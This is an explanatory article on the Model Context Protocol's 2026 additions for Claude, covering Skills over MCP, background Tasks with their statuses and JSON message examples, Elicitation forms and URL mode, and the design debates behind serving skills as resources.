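# Skills and background tasks supplied to Claude by MCP servers

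## What Claude could and could not do with outside servers before 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software and data. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, launched it in November 2024. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic expanded what a server, the program at the far end of such a connection, can do for Claude. Skills over MCP lets a server send written instructions, called skills, along with its tools. Tasks lets a server run a long job in the background while Claude does other work, and Elicitation lets a server prompt the user for an answer or approval partway through a job. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) lists Skills over MCP as a public beta and Tasks and Elicitation as generally available, though access depends on the customer's plan. File Uploads, for passing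 documents to a server, was still to come.

### Servers, clients and tools

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI assistant to read a company's document store wrote code for that one assistant and that one store. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), explains that the protocol was created because every new data source needed its own integration. For example, connecting five applications to ten services takes fifty integrations if developers build each pairing separately. If all fifteen follow one standard, developers need only fifteen implementations, one for each application or service. The project's current introduction, Model Context Protocol (2026), compares MCP to a USB-C port, which accepts any device with the right plug.

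A server is a program that offers something to an AI application through MCP. It may run on the user's machine, as a server for local files does, or on the computers of the company whose service it gives access to. The client is the AI application that connects to the server, such as Claude or the programming agent Claude Code. (The specification calls the application the host and uses "client" for the component inside it that maintains the connection to a single server.) Anthropic uses "connector" for a server that a user has added to Claude.

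Servers could offer tools, resources, and prompts. Tools are actions the server can carry out, such as creating a calendar entry. Resources are content to read, such as a file or a record. Prompts are prepared templates for requests to the model. A database server might have a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes how the tables are related, and a prompt that includes a few example queries.

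Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* gives the user control over prompts, typically through a menu or a slash command. The application controls resources, and the model chooses which tools to use. A server could therefore already supply written guidance as a prompt, but the guidance reached Claude only if a user knew about the prompt and selected it.

A tool call is a request from the model, sent by the client, that a server carry out one named action. The architecture overview from Model Context Protocol follows one through a weather server, and the exchange starts before the user has typed anything. The client sends an `initialize` message with the version of the protocol it uses and the features it supports, and the server replies in kind. (The 2026-07-28 revision of MCP dropped this opening handshake, so that each request now stands alone.) Next the client sends `tools/list`. The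 server returns an entry for each tool, containing

- a unique name, here `weather_current`;
- a title for people to read;
- a description of what the tool does and when to use it;
- an input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts.

The client merges the entries from all its servers into one list and passes the list to the model.

Suppose the user asks whether it is cold in San Francisco. The model reads the question and the list of tools, then writes a request for `weather_current` with San Francisco as the location and imperial units. The model never contacts the server itself. The client finds which server the tool belongs to and sends that server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name, the two arguments and an identifying number. The server looks up the weather and returns the result under the same number. The client adds the result to the conversation,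 and the model uses it to answer the user.

Because the model starts tool calls by itself, the tools page of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse one. This is a "should" rather than a "must", so each client's developers decide whether to let people refuse calls and how refusal works.

The first version of MCP ran on users' own computers. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described a Claude desktop app that started each server as a separate process and exchanged messages with it directly. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and let anyone use the specification. By December 2025 the competing products ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, and Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, counted 10,000 active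 servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. Soria Parra had created the protocol at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to a new fund under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block made the founding contributions, and Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft joined as top-tier members. No single vendor has owned the standard since. As a result, the new features in the November 2026 release are part of the open specification and its extensions, so a server that uses them can also work with other companies' clients, according to *Claude重磅升级MCP* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

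### The context window

A language model answers from what it learned in training and from the text it is given. The context window limits the length of that text, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text includes the application's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far, with every result that a tool has returned.

The list of tools also goes into the context, since the model cannot call a tool it has no description of. A server with a hundred tools takes up the same space whether Claude uses ten of them or none, and a second server adds its own hundred. Willison (2025), in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, named token use as the protocol's most significant limitation. GitHub's official server alone took tens of thousands of tokens, and adding a few more servers left little space for the work.

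A comparison Anthropic published that December also listed MCP definitions as "loaded upfront". Claude can now fetch tool definitions as it needs them. 凤凰网 reported Anthropic's figure that this saves more than 85% of the space the definitions occupy when a user has several servers connected. At that rate, 40,000 tokens of definitions would shrink to fewer than 6,000. Willison's complaint is less accurate now than it was in 2025, but it explains why the people designing skills were so careful about what entered the model's context and when.

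### Skills and progressive disclosure

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025. They came out of work on Claude Code, which handled general knowledge work well but, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), often lacked the procedural knowledge that real business tasks need. For example, a capable model may know a great deal about sales contracts in general but not know the order in which a particular firm checks its own.

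A skill is a folder. The one file it must contain is SKILL.md, a text file that opens with a short block of metadata, a name and a description at minimum, and continues with instructions in ordinary language. An invented example:

```
---
name: renewal-review
description: Reviews customers whose contracts end soon.
  Use for any question about renewals.
---
1. Find contracts ending this quarter in the sales database.
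2. Search the team's messages for complaints by each customer.
3. List the customers by contract value. Mark open complaints.
```

The folder may also hold scripts that the model can run, reference documents, templates, or anything else the skill's writer wants to include. The format has little else to it. Some people objected at the time that it was too simple to count as a feature, since developers had long been leaving text files of instructions for their coding agents. Willison reported the objection but considered the simplicity the main attraction.

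Skills load in stages, an approach Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. Agent Skills, the home page of the standard, divides the process into discovery, activation and execution. At discovery, the application puts the name and description of every available skill into the context window. At activation, the model matches the task to a description and reads that skill's whole SKILL.md file. During execution, it follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as directed.

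Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files. Claude already understood PDFs but had trouble manipulating them, for instance filling in a form. The skill's main file refers to two others, one of which contains instructions for forms. After reading the main file, Claude reads the form instructions only if the user wants a form filled in. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the fields from a form. Claude can run the script without reading the script or the PDF into the context window. The script also works the same way each time, which is not guaranteed when a model does the task by generating text.

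Suppose there are 20 skills, each with a description of 100 tokens and a text of 5,000. Anthropic's *Skills overview* puts the name and description at about 100 tokens per skill, while 5,000 is an illustrative size for a detailed procedure. Listing all 20 skills takes 20 × 100 = 2,000 tokens, and loading all 20 texts takes 20 × 5,000 = 100,000. A request that calls for one skill requires only the list and one text, or 7,000 tokens, about a fourteenth of the number needed to load everything.

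More generally, if *n* is the number of skills, *k* the number that a job needs, *d* the length of a description and *t* the length of a text, progressive disclosure uses *nd* + *kt* tokens, while loading everything at the start uses *nt*. In the illustration, progressive disclosure uses fewer tokens unless the job needs all 20 skills, which hardly ever happens. It then uses 102,000 tokens, 2,000 more than loading everything, because of the descriptions. The *nd* term grows with every skill added, whether or not the skill is used. A thousand skills with descriptions of this length would take 100,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything.

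It also makes the description important, because the model decides whether to open a skill from those hundred tokens alone. If the description is vague, the model may not open the skill, even if the procedure inside is excellent. For this reason, Anthropic advised writers to take particular care over the name and description.

Unlike MCP tools, skills require the model to have a file system from which to read the skill folder and, for scripts, an environment in which to run code. Willison considered this requirement the biggest difference between skills and earlier attempts to extend what models can do. Skills are folders of text, so they are not tied to Claude. On the day of the launch, Willison pointed out that a user could direct OpenAI's or Google's command-line agents to a skill folder, ask them to read it, and expect it to work.

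On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the Agent Skills format as an open standard. By 22 October 2026, when the company gave that standard to the Agentic AI Foundation too, more than 70 platforms had adopted it, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic counted a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. These figures measure how widely the format has spread, but they are little evidence of how useful any one skill is.

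### The two gaps

At the end of 2025, Claude had one standard for reaching outside systems, MCP, and another for written procedures, skills. Customers wanted to know which to use. Willison had suggested that skills might prove more important than MCP, since an agent with a command line can do nearly everything he would want from an MCP server and can look up how a program works when it needs to. Anthropic answered in *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* (2025) that the two do different jobs. A server gives Claude access to a system, and a skill explains what to do with that access. The company compared this to a hardware store that stocks everything needed to mend a cabinet, where a customer who has never mended one still needs help from an employee who knows how.

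MCP servers gave Claude tools but not the skills for using them. A user who connected the workplace software Notion to Claude got tools for searching, reading and creating pages, but Claude had to guess which pages to consult before a meeting and what the finished notes should look like. Notion had written skills for such jobs, but the user had to find and install them separately. Otherwise, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit*, users before the November release had to write the guidance into the prompt themselves or maintain a skill of their own.

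Cornelißen's account is a little too bleak in one respect, because servers always provided some guidance. Each tool had a description, and a server could also include usage hints and the prompts already mentioned. Anthropic advised developers to keep this material generic. A server for the sales software Salesforce might explain query syntax, but instructions on which records to check first and how to compare them with recent Slack conversations belonged in a skill. The invented renewal review above needs this kind of knowledge, because its first two steps use tools on different servers and neither server's list of tools would show that the steps belong together.

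Keeping skills separate from servers had some advantages. One skill could draw on several servers and one server could support dozens of skills, so a team could improve its procedure without touching the connection. A software vendor also wouldn't know how a given team liked its pipeline reviews. But much of what Claude lacked was the vendor's own knowledge of how its tools fit together, and keeping that knowledge in separate skills mostly created extra work. If a vendor renamed or replaced a tool, every copy of a skill that mentioned the old one was out of date until somebody updated it. Plugins, which can package skills and connectors together, spared users some of the assembly, but the instructions were still in a package the user installed rather than on the server they described.

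Claude also had to wait for a tool call to finish before it could continue, 凤凰网 reported, until the change of November 2026. In the weather example, the client sends a numbered request, and the server's reply to that number is the result itself. Until the reply arrives, the client has nothing to add to the conversation and Claude can't continue. The wait for a temperature in San Francisco is too short to notice. But if the tool starts a forty-minute analysis of a year's sales, or hands a job to another AI agent, Claude sits idle until the result arrives, even if the user also asked for other things it could have done meanwhile. A server could send progress notices during a long operation, which let a client show how far the job had got but did not give Claude a result to work with. The session-based protocol did list an experimental feature, already named Tasks, for collecting a result later.

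## Background tasks and questions to the user, from the first design to the one Claude uses

### When the model did the checking

Developers whose tools ran for minutes or hours often split one slow tool into several quick ones. Bansal and Chang (2025) give a typical pattern in *Tasks*. `start_long_running_tool` begins the work and immediately returns a token, such as a job number. The model then passes the token to `get_long_running_tool_status` to check whether the job is still running, and to `get_long_running_tool_result` to get the outcome. Each call is short, so the model can do other things between calls.

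*Tasks* is SEP-1686. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the numbered document for proposing a change to MCP. Bansal and Chang filed *Tasks* on 20 October 2025 and supported it with six cases from Amazon's teams and customers.

In one case, an Amazon team had put its code migration tools behind an MCP server. The tools run jobs that upgrade software across several repositories and take anywhere from minutes to hours. The model invented job names if it hadn't listed the jobs first, and the team had to debug this. In another case, a research tool sent out several agents to gather material for a report. The model would call the checking tool once, write that it was "waiting", end its turn, and do nothing until the user sent another message. Developers could add a `wait` tool to keep the turn going, but the model still couldn't do anything else while it waited, which was the original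 problem.

Keeping the whole job in a single tool call was no better for jobs of this length. Amazon's test system runs suites of thousands of tests, and a call covering a whole suite would last for hours and time out on the client or the server. The client also had no way to check whether a call was still running, and if the result got lost on the way back, it had to make the call again. Repeating a weather lookup hardly matters, but some of Amazon's life sciences customers were running drug-interaction analyses that took several hours. Bansal and Chang expected those customers to stay with their existing platforms if MCP offered nothing better.

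These are anecdotes from one company, chosen to support a proposal, and they don't include a count of how often a model lost track of a job. Newer models may well lose track less often. Even a model that never does has to make a tool call for every check and read every reply, so its context window fills up with messages reporting no change. The client couldn't take over the checking, because the split into start, status and result tools was only a convention. Another server might use two tools or five, with different names.

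### The experimental design of November 2025

SEP-1686 moved the checking from the model to the client. A task is the server's record of a job that continues after the server has answered the tool call. The client uses the task's identifier to request its status and result. Since this part of the client is ordinary software, it can check every few seconds without involving the model, and it won't make up a job name.

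In Bansal and Chang's proposal, the client generated the task's identifier and sent it with the request. The client could therefore ask about a task before the server had created it, so the server had to send a separate notice once the task existed. In the specification of 25 November 2025, the server instead answered the request with the details of the new task. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) labelled the feature experimental and warned that its design might change.

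*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes how a job runs in this version. The client first checks that both the server and the tool support tasks. It then calls the tool with an extra `task` field, which includes the lifetime it requests for the task. The server returns the task's details at once, and the client begins polling, which means checking the status at intervals. When the status becomes `completed`, the client sends a `tasks/result` message to fetch the result. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification also let the server supply an immediate response for the model, so that the model could continue with other work.

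This design lasted eight months. SEP-2663, the proposal from Model Context Protocol that replaced it, explains what went wrong.

The worst fault was in `tasks/result`. Suppose a 40-minute job needs an answer from the user after two minutes. The server changes the task's status to `input_required`, but the status reply has no place for the question, so the client has to call `tasks/result` early to open a stream through which the server can send it. That call stays open until the job finishes, so one question ties up a connection for the other 38 minutes, although tasks were meant to make such long connections unnecessary.

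Negotiating task support was also awkward. The server declared whether it accepted tasks for tool calls in general, and each tool had its own field indicating whether it accepted them. The client was not allowed to add the `task` field to a call if the tool didn't support it, so it had to fetch and store the full list of tools before starting any task. SEP-2663 calls this arrangement "confusing, implicit, and easy to get wrong".

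Another method, `tasks/list`, returned the tasks a server was holding. A server should show each caller only that caller's tasks, but some servers can't tell their callers apart. On those servers, a task's identifier may be its only protection, and a list would reveal it to other callers. Servers could have limited each list to one session (one continuous connection between a client and a server), but by then MCP's maintainers were removing sessions from the protocol.

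The 2025 version had also let the client keep a task's record and the server poll it, which a server could do while waiting for a user to answer a question. A new rule barring servers from sending unprompted requests to clients made that impossible too.

### The 2026-07-28 revision and its extensions

The removal of sessions was part of a wider change in how MCP works. A popular remote server usually runs as several identical copies, with a load balancer distributing requests among them. Under the older protocol, the client and server made an agreement in an opening handshake, and later messages relied on it. If the next request reached a different copy, that copy had no record of the agreement. Operators therefore had to send each user back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store of sessions.

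The revision of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless. Copes's *Stateless MCP* explains that each request now carries everything the server needs to handle it, and an application that has to keep state between calls passes an explicit identifier from one to the next. As a result, a server can run behind a plain round-robin load balancer, which sends each request to the next copy of the server in turn (Model Context Protocol, *2026-07-28 release candidate*, 2026). A client can send `server/discover` at any time to find out what a server supports.

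Statelessness also changed how a server requests information. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a move from two-way communication to requests and responses, so the server now sends messages only in reply to the client. If a server needs more information before it can answer, it returns a result marked `input_required` that contains its questions. The client collects the answers and resends the original request with them attached. The specification calls this a multi round-trip request.

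Tasks returned in this revision as an extension, an optional addition to MCP with its own version number, which client and server must both declare. Some extensions existed in November 2025, but they had no formal process behind them. SEP-2133 supplied one. According to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*, it gave each extension

- a unique name built like a reversed web domain, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks`;
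- a place in the lists of capabilities that clients and servers exchange;
- its own repository and maintainers;
- a release schedule separate from that of the core protocol;
- a defined path from experimental to official status.

The July revision came with two official extensions, Tasks and MCP Apps. MCP Apps lets a server display an interactive page inside the AI application.

The maintainers moved Tasks out of the core and into an extension so that it could change without waiting for the next revision of the whole protocol. They had found serious faults in one version and expected to learn more from use. The plan in SEP-2663 is to return Tasks to the core once the design is stable and widely adopted. The proposal became final on 15 May 2026, according to *ext/tasks*, panyam's documentation for a software library that implements it.

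### From tool call to result

The client declares support for tasks by including the extension's name in the list of capabilities it sends with each request. It repeats the declaration every time because the server doesn't retain the previous request. The declaration means only that the client can handle a task, not that it is requesting one.

The server alone determines, for each call, whether it becomes a task. A report tool might return a one-page summary directly but create a task for a full year's figures. If the server creates a task, the reply's `resultType` field is `task`. The client has to be ready for either kind of reply, but it no longer has to look up each tool in advance. At present only tool calls can become tasks.

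A server must never return a task to a client that has not declared support. If it can't do the job any other way, it returns an error naming the missing extension. (The accepted proposal numbers this error -32021, while another official text, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, has -32003. Developers who test for the number should check which one their software uses.)

The server must finish creating the task before it replies. If it stores its records on several machines that take a moment to sync, it must wait until they do. Otherwise, a client that looked up a new task and got "not found" couldn't tell whether the server had lost the task or hadn't recorded it yet.

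From then on, the client has three messages it can send, each with the task's identifier:

- `tasks/get` asks for the current status. Once the job is over, the reply also contains the result or the error, so the old `tasks/result` is no longer necessary.
- `tasks/update` delivers answers to questions that the server has asked during the job.
- `tasks/cancel` asks the server to stop.

Earlier drafts had no `tasks/update`, and the client sent its answers inside `tasks/get`. A client that gets no reply because the connection failed will normally send the same message again, so a repeated `tasks/get` could have submitted the same answer twice. Now `tasks/get` only reads, so the client can safely repeat it. This design requires one extra exchange of messages each time the server asks for something.

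Clients poll by default, though a server may also offer to send notices when a task's status changes. The specification recommends that clients save task identifiers to disk. If a client crashes, it can restart and continue polling with the same identifier, whereas a blocked tool call would have been lost along with its connection. Because `tasks/list` no longer exists, a client that loses the identifier has no standard way to find the task again.

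Servers must make identifiers too random to guess, and SEP-2663 also requires them to check, on every request, that the caller has permission to see the task. The protocol is stateless, but a task usually runs on one particular copy of the server. Clients that connect over the web therefore put the identifier in a header of each task message, where a load balancer can read it and send the message to the right copy.

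The specification does not require the model to keep working while a task runs. A client may do all the polling internally and pass the model only the final result, so that the model waits as it did before. Anthropic chose to build its client so that Claude can continue with other work. 凤凰网 reported that Claude can hand over an agent's entire run this way, as well as a single slow operation. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Tasks publicly in October 2026, before the November release.

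### The five statuses

| Status | Meaning | What the reply to `tasks/get` adds |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The job is in progress. | Sometimes a progress message |
| `input_required` | The server needs input before the job can continue. | The server's questions |
| `completed` | The tool has returned a result. | The result |
| `failed` | A protocol error ended the job. | The error |
| `cancelled` | The job stopped before it was complete. | Sometimes a reason |

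A task can move back and forth between `working` and `input_required`. The other three statuses are final.

A `completed` task may still contain a failure. MCP messages use the JSON-RPC format, in which a reply contains either a result or an error. An error means that the request itself failed, for example because of an internal server fault. If the tool ran but couldn't do what the model wanted, it returns an ordinary result with the `isError` field set to true. The official sample of such a result has the text "Failed to process request: invalid input". Direct tool calls make the same distinction, and tasks preserve it so that `tasks/get` returns exactly what the client would have received by waiting for a direct call.

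This lets developers keep their existing code for reading tool results, but the task's status is easy to misread. A client that shows a green tick beside every completed task will also show one beside jobs that achieved nothing, unless it checks `isError`. Whether a problem leads to a `failed` task or a completed task with an error depends partly on how the server reports it. In the official example of a `failed` task, the tool had exceeded another service's rate limit, but a different developer might have returned that as a tool result.

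The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it need not stop the task. The acknowledgement is empty and confirms only that the server received the request. The work may finish before the cancellation takes effect, in which case the task ends as `completed`, or the server may be unable to stop safely halfway through. In Vaswani's demonstration the server did stop, and the task's last update, with the status `cancelled`, came about ten seconds after the task was created. But the specification allows a client to stop tracking a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, so a user who presses "stop" in such a client may never learn whether the task stopped.

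### A twelve-minute job

Suppose a user asks Claude to move a company's orders into a new database table and delete the old one. The server needs 12 minutes. It spends eight minutes copying the records, deletes the old table, and then spends four minutes checking the new one. The tool, the server and the numbers are invented, and the messages below leave out some routine fields.

Claude requests the tool, and the client sends the call with its capabilities:

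```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "replace_orders_table",
    "arguments": { "old": "orders_2019", "new": "orders" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} },
        "extensions": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server creates a task and replies:

```json
{
  "result": {
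    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "b41c9e70-5d2f-4a8e-9c13-7f06e2d8a95b",
    "status": "working",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000
  }
}
```

The last two fields are in milliseconds. `pollIntervalMs` is the suggested time between the client's polls, here five seconds. `ttlMs` is the task's lifetime, counted from its creation, here an hour. After that, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it.

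If nothing interrupts the job, it lasts 12 × 60 = 720 seconds, and the client polls about 720 ÷ 5 = 144 times. Under the old workaround, the model would have had to make these checks. If each check and its reply took 100 tokens, they would have added 14,400 tokens to the context window, nearly all of them to report that the job was still running. A model would probably have checked less often and so received the result later.

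One official sample combines the same five-second interval with a task lifetime (`ttlMs`) of 60,000 milliseconds, or one minute. A developer who copied those values for this job would allow the server to discard the task after about 12 polls, with 11 minutes of work left. The server may keep the task longer or raise the value while the job is running, but the client can't count on either.

At 10:08 the server has copied the records and wants approval before it deletes anything. The next reply to `tasks/get` contains the question:

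```json
{
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "b41c9e70-5d2f-4a8e-9c13-7f06e2d8a95b",
    "status": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm-delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete orders_2019? This cannot be undone.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
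            "properties": { "delete_table": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["delete_table"]
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

(The `resultType` is `complete` because the server has fully answered the status request. The job's own progress is under `status`.)

The client shows the user a form with the message and a yes-or-no field. Say the user takes three minutes to respond. The client goes on polling, and another 36 replies arrive with the same question in them. Each has the key `confirm-delete`, so the client can recognise the repeats and show the form only once. The server may not use that key for any other question during the task. When the user agrees, the client sends the answer under the same key:

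```json
{
  "method": "tasks/update",
  "params": {
    "taskId": "b41c9e70-5d2f-4a8e-9c13-7f06e2d8a95b",
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm-delete": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "delete_table": true }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server acknowledges this with an empty result. The next poll or two may still show `input_required`, since the server can acknowledge an answer before it has updated the task. Then the status returns to `working`, and at 10:15, after about 180 polls, the client receives `completed` with the tool's result. Claude could have worked on something else during those 15 minutes. If the user had gone to lunch at 10:08 and come back after 11:00, the task might have been gone, because its lifetime keeps running while the server waits for an answer.

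### Elicitation

The question in this example is an elicitation, a request for the user's input or approval that the server sends and the client presents. Elicitation entered MCP before tasks did, in the specification of 18 June 2025, and at first offered only forms. Glama's *Elicitation*, a copy of that version's page, forbids servers from asking for sensitive information. It also recommends that applications show which server is asking and let users review their answers before sending them.

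The ban was sensible because anything a user types into a form, including a password, passes through the client on its way to the server. But some servers need a password or a payment. For these cases, Barbettini and Dawson proposed in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* that the server send a link. The user opens the link in a browser and enters the information there, so it never reaches the client. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) included both form and URL modes by that November.

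Servers use forms to ask for ordinary information and decisions, such as which of two accounts to use or whether to go ahead with a deletion. Vercel's *MCP elicitation form vs URL mode* points out that an agent that can't ask the user either stalls or makes up an answer. Servers must not use forms to ask for passwords, API keys (secret codes that give a program access to a service) or other credentials. Those require a link, as do payments and signing in to another company's service.

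A dishonest server could use a link to send the user to a fake sign-in page. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard that adopted MCP's design for elicitation, requires the client to show which site a link leads to and get the user's consent before opening it.

The user can accept, decline or cancel. Accepting a form sends its contents to the server. Declining is an explicit refusal, and cancelling means the user closed the question without deciding. A well-made server treats a refusal and a cancellation differently. After a refusal it might leave the old table in place and finish the rest of the job, while after a cancellation it might ask again later.

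According to the Model Context Protocol page on elicitation, a client declares which modes it supports, and a server must not use any others. An empty declaration means the client supports only forms, which keeps older clients working.

A server can ask the user questions before it creates a task or while the task is running. If the server needs an answer to decide whether to start the job, it asks first, through the multi round-trip exchange described above. SEP-2663 recommends resolving all such questions before creating the task. The server includes later questions, like the one about the old table, in its replies to `tasks/get`. In both cases, the client has to give the user the same information and take the same precautions.

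Servers can use `input_required` to get a task's input from a person or from sampling, in which the server asks the client's model to generate text. A developer who wants a human decision therefore has to send an elicitation.

### What the question cannot guarantee

Anthropic's examples of elicitation mostly concern actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Cornelißen reports that Supabase, which hosts databases, asks the user to confirm the cost before creating a paid project, and asks again before running destructive database commands. Railway, which hosts applications, asks before deleting a service. GitHub makes the user type a repository's name before deleting it, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "yes".

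Cornelißen thinks the server is the right place for these checks because it has the information about a tool call's consequences. This seems correct for the examples given. Before a tool call, the client can show the user the tool's name and arguments, but it usually doesn't have the information Supabase has that a new project will cost money every month.

The weakness is that the server also chooses whether to ask. Smith (2026) writes in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* that the new features let tool builders require human approval before risky actions. Users, however, can't use elicitation to require anything of a server. The specification allows a server to ask but doesn't oblige it to, so a server that deletes a repository without asking complies with the protocol as fully as GitHub's does.

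Even a careful developer can only add questions where they expect trouble. A server that asks before running destructive database commands has to recognise them. A command to delete a table is easy to spot, but a command that changes prices looks routine even when it lacks the condition limiting it to one product and would overwrite every price in the table. If the server has a second tool that can produce the same result, the developer also has to remember to add the question there.

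Some clients don't support elicitation. A server must not send the question to these clients, so its developer has to decide in advance whether the tool should refuse or go ahead without an answer. Refusing is safer, but it makes the tool useless to anyone using such a client.

A dishonest server is a harder case. It writes its own question, so it can describe a deletion as routine maintenance, and the client can't compare that description with what the server is about to do. The server also receives the answer. If the user declines, nothing in the protocol prevents the server from continuing, and `tasks/cancel` doesn't force it to stop.

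Elicitation therefore helps prevent mistakes by the model or a hurried user when the server is honest and its developer has thought about what could go wrong. Only the client can protect the user from the server itself, by asking for approval before it sends a tool call. In the database example, the client would ask at 10:00, when the user could still keep the request from reaching the server, whereas the server asks at 10:08, when it already has the access it needs to delete the table.

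## How the protocol for serving skills was designed, from early 2026 to September 2026

Tasks and Elicitation changed what happens after a server starts a job, but they did not provide the missing instructions for a server's tools. Developers had begun to provide these on their own. According to Arcade's *skills over mcp explained*, four projects invented incompatible formats for skills, so a client written for one format could not read the others.

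SEP-2076, one attempt at a standard, would have made skills a new basic element of MCP, alongside tools, resources and prompts. People disagreed about whether MCP needed another element, and an interest group formed on 1 February 2026 to work on this. The group's page from March, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-skills*, still described the community as undecided. On 16 April the group became a working group, with a charter to produce specifications.

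SEP-2640, a proposal to serve skills as resources, followed on 23 April. Hungerford (2026), one of MCP's maintainers, counted more than 50 contributors from over 25 organisations. According to the working group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, the final version was merged on 13 September 2026. SEP-2076 is missing from the Model Context Protocol list of proposals.

### The alternatives

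The simplest option required no change to MCP. For example, a hosting company's server could offer a tool called `get_restore_guide` that returned the procedure for restoring a backup, and nearly every client could call it.

*Skills as a first-class MCP primitive/capability*, a GitHub request for a new protocol element, gives two objections to serving skills as tools. Clients put every tool definition into the context on every request, and a tool implies an action, whereas a skill is something to read. h3manth's *skills over mcp* adds that MCP has no `tools/read`, so a client can't get a short list of tools first and the details of one tool later.

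The point about context is weaker now that Claude fetches tool definitions on demand, and one tool with the skill's name as a parameter could return any number of guides. But the client still couldn't distinguish `get_restore_guide` from any other action, so it couldn't show the guide in the user's list of skills or offer to switch it off there.

Prompts were unsuitable because the user has to select them, but they work as a substitute for skills in older clients. PAIML's *Chapter 12.8*, from the manual for a software library, describes a server that offers the same text as a skill and as a prompt. The library generates both from one source, so they are identical byte for byte.

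A server can also send a general text about itself, called its instructions, which clients usually give the model at the start. This works for a few sentences that apply to every job, but it wastes space for long procedures because the model receives all of them whichever one it needs. *SEP-2640 Skills over MCP*, a demonstration on GitHub's server, replaced the server's instructions with skills.

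Resources are closer to what a skill needs. Each has an address, as a file does, and a client can list them without reading them all. But according to *Skills as a first-class MCP primitive/capability*, the client can't tell whether a plain resource contains instructions or data. A document with the sentence "delete the old records" might be an operations guide or a customer's complaint. Many clients also hadn't implemented resources, which remained a problem after the group chose them.

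A new element would have removed the ambiguity, because a client could treat anything in a server's list of skills as a skill. The server could also notify the client when the list changed. helloeve, who submitted a proposal to make skills a native part of MCP, objected that resources force clients to parse text to find out which tools or other elements a skill requires. A SKILL.md file might mention a tool only in the middle of a sentence, while a native skill could name it in a field that the client recognizes.

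One objection to SEP-2076 was that it reduced each skill to a named block of text (pja-ant, 2026, *Add draft SEP for Skills Extension*). A skill's main file may refer to other files in its folder by path, such as `references/policy.md`, and those references still work if the server offers each file as a resource instead.

One reviewer of pja-ant's draft thought resources were the more complicated choice, because the server would have to list every file in a skill before anyone used it, and because applications already used resources for other purposes. Another member of the group, olaservo, replied that the prefix `skill://` would distinguish skills from other resources. MCP's design principles also favour building on existing elements, so olaservo wanted supporters of a new element to show something that resources couldn't do in practice.

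Neither side had much evidence from use. The draft at first claimed that the community had "explicitly pushed back" on added complexity, and cited one GitHub discussion. The reviewer pointed out that one discussion did not represent the community, and pja-ant softened the wording. A better argument for resources was that the maintainers could still add a new element later if an extension built on resources turned out to be too limited, whereas an element in the core protocol is hard to remove.

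On 14 February the group also limited its scope by deciding that served skills should instruct the model, not supply code to run on the user's machine. Another reviewer asked whether loading a skill could also load the tools it needs, and pja-ant left that to clients.

### The index file

In pja-ant's first draft, dated 17 March 2026, the client found a server's skills by sending `resources/list` with `skill://` as a filter. But the filter was only a proposal, SEP-2093, so the extension would have had to wait for it and for the next version of MCP.

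A week later pja-ant replaced the filter with an index, a resource at the fixed address `skill://index.json`. It listed each skill's name, description and address, and any client that could read resources could read it. The extension no longer depended on any change to MCP.

The MCP index followed a convention for websites. As specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* explains, a site can list its skills in a file at `/.well-known/agent-skills/index.json`, with a SHA-256 checksum for each. A SHA-256 checksum is a 256-bit number calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. pja-ant left the checksums out of the MCP index because an authenticated connection already protects files from alteration in transit.

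The index was optional, and a client could read any skill whose address it knew, listed or not. A reviewer had pointed out that GitHub's server could not list every skill in every repository. For cases like this, the index could include a template such as `skill://docs/{product}/SKILL.md`. The user would fill in the blank, with suggestions from the server.

GitHub's needs also affected the naming rule. Originally a skill's path and its name were the same, but GitHub wanted to arrange skills in nested folders, and a skill's name can't contain a slash. So pja-ant let the path and the name differ. A reviewer found this odd, since a client would have to open the file to learn the skill's name. They compromised by requiring only the last part of the path to match the name.

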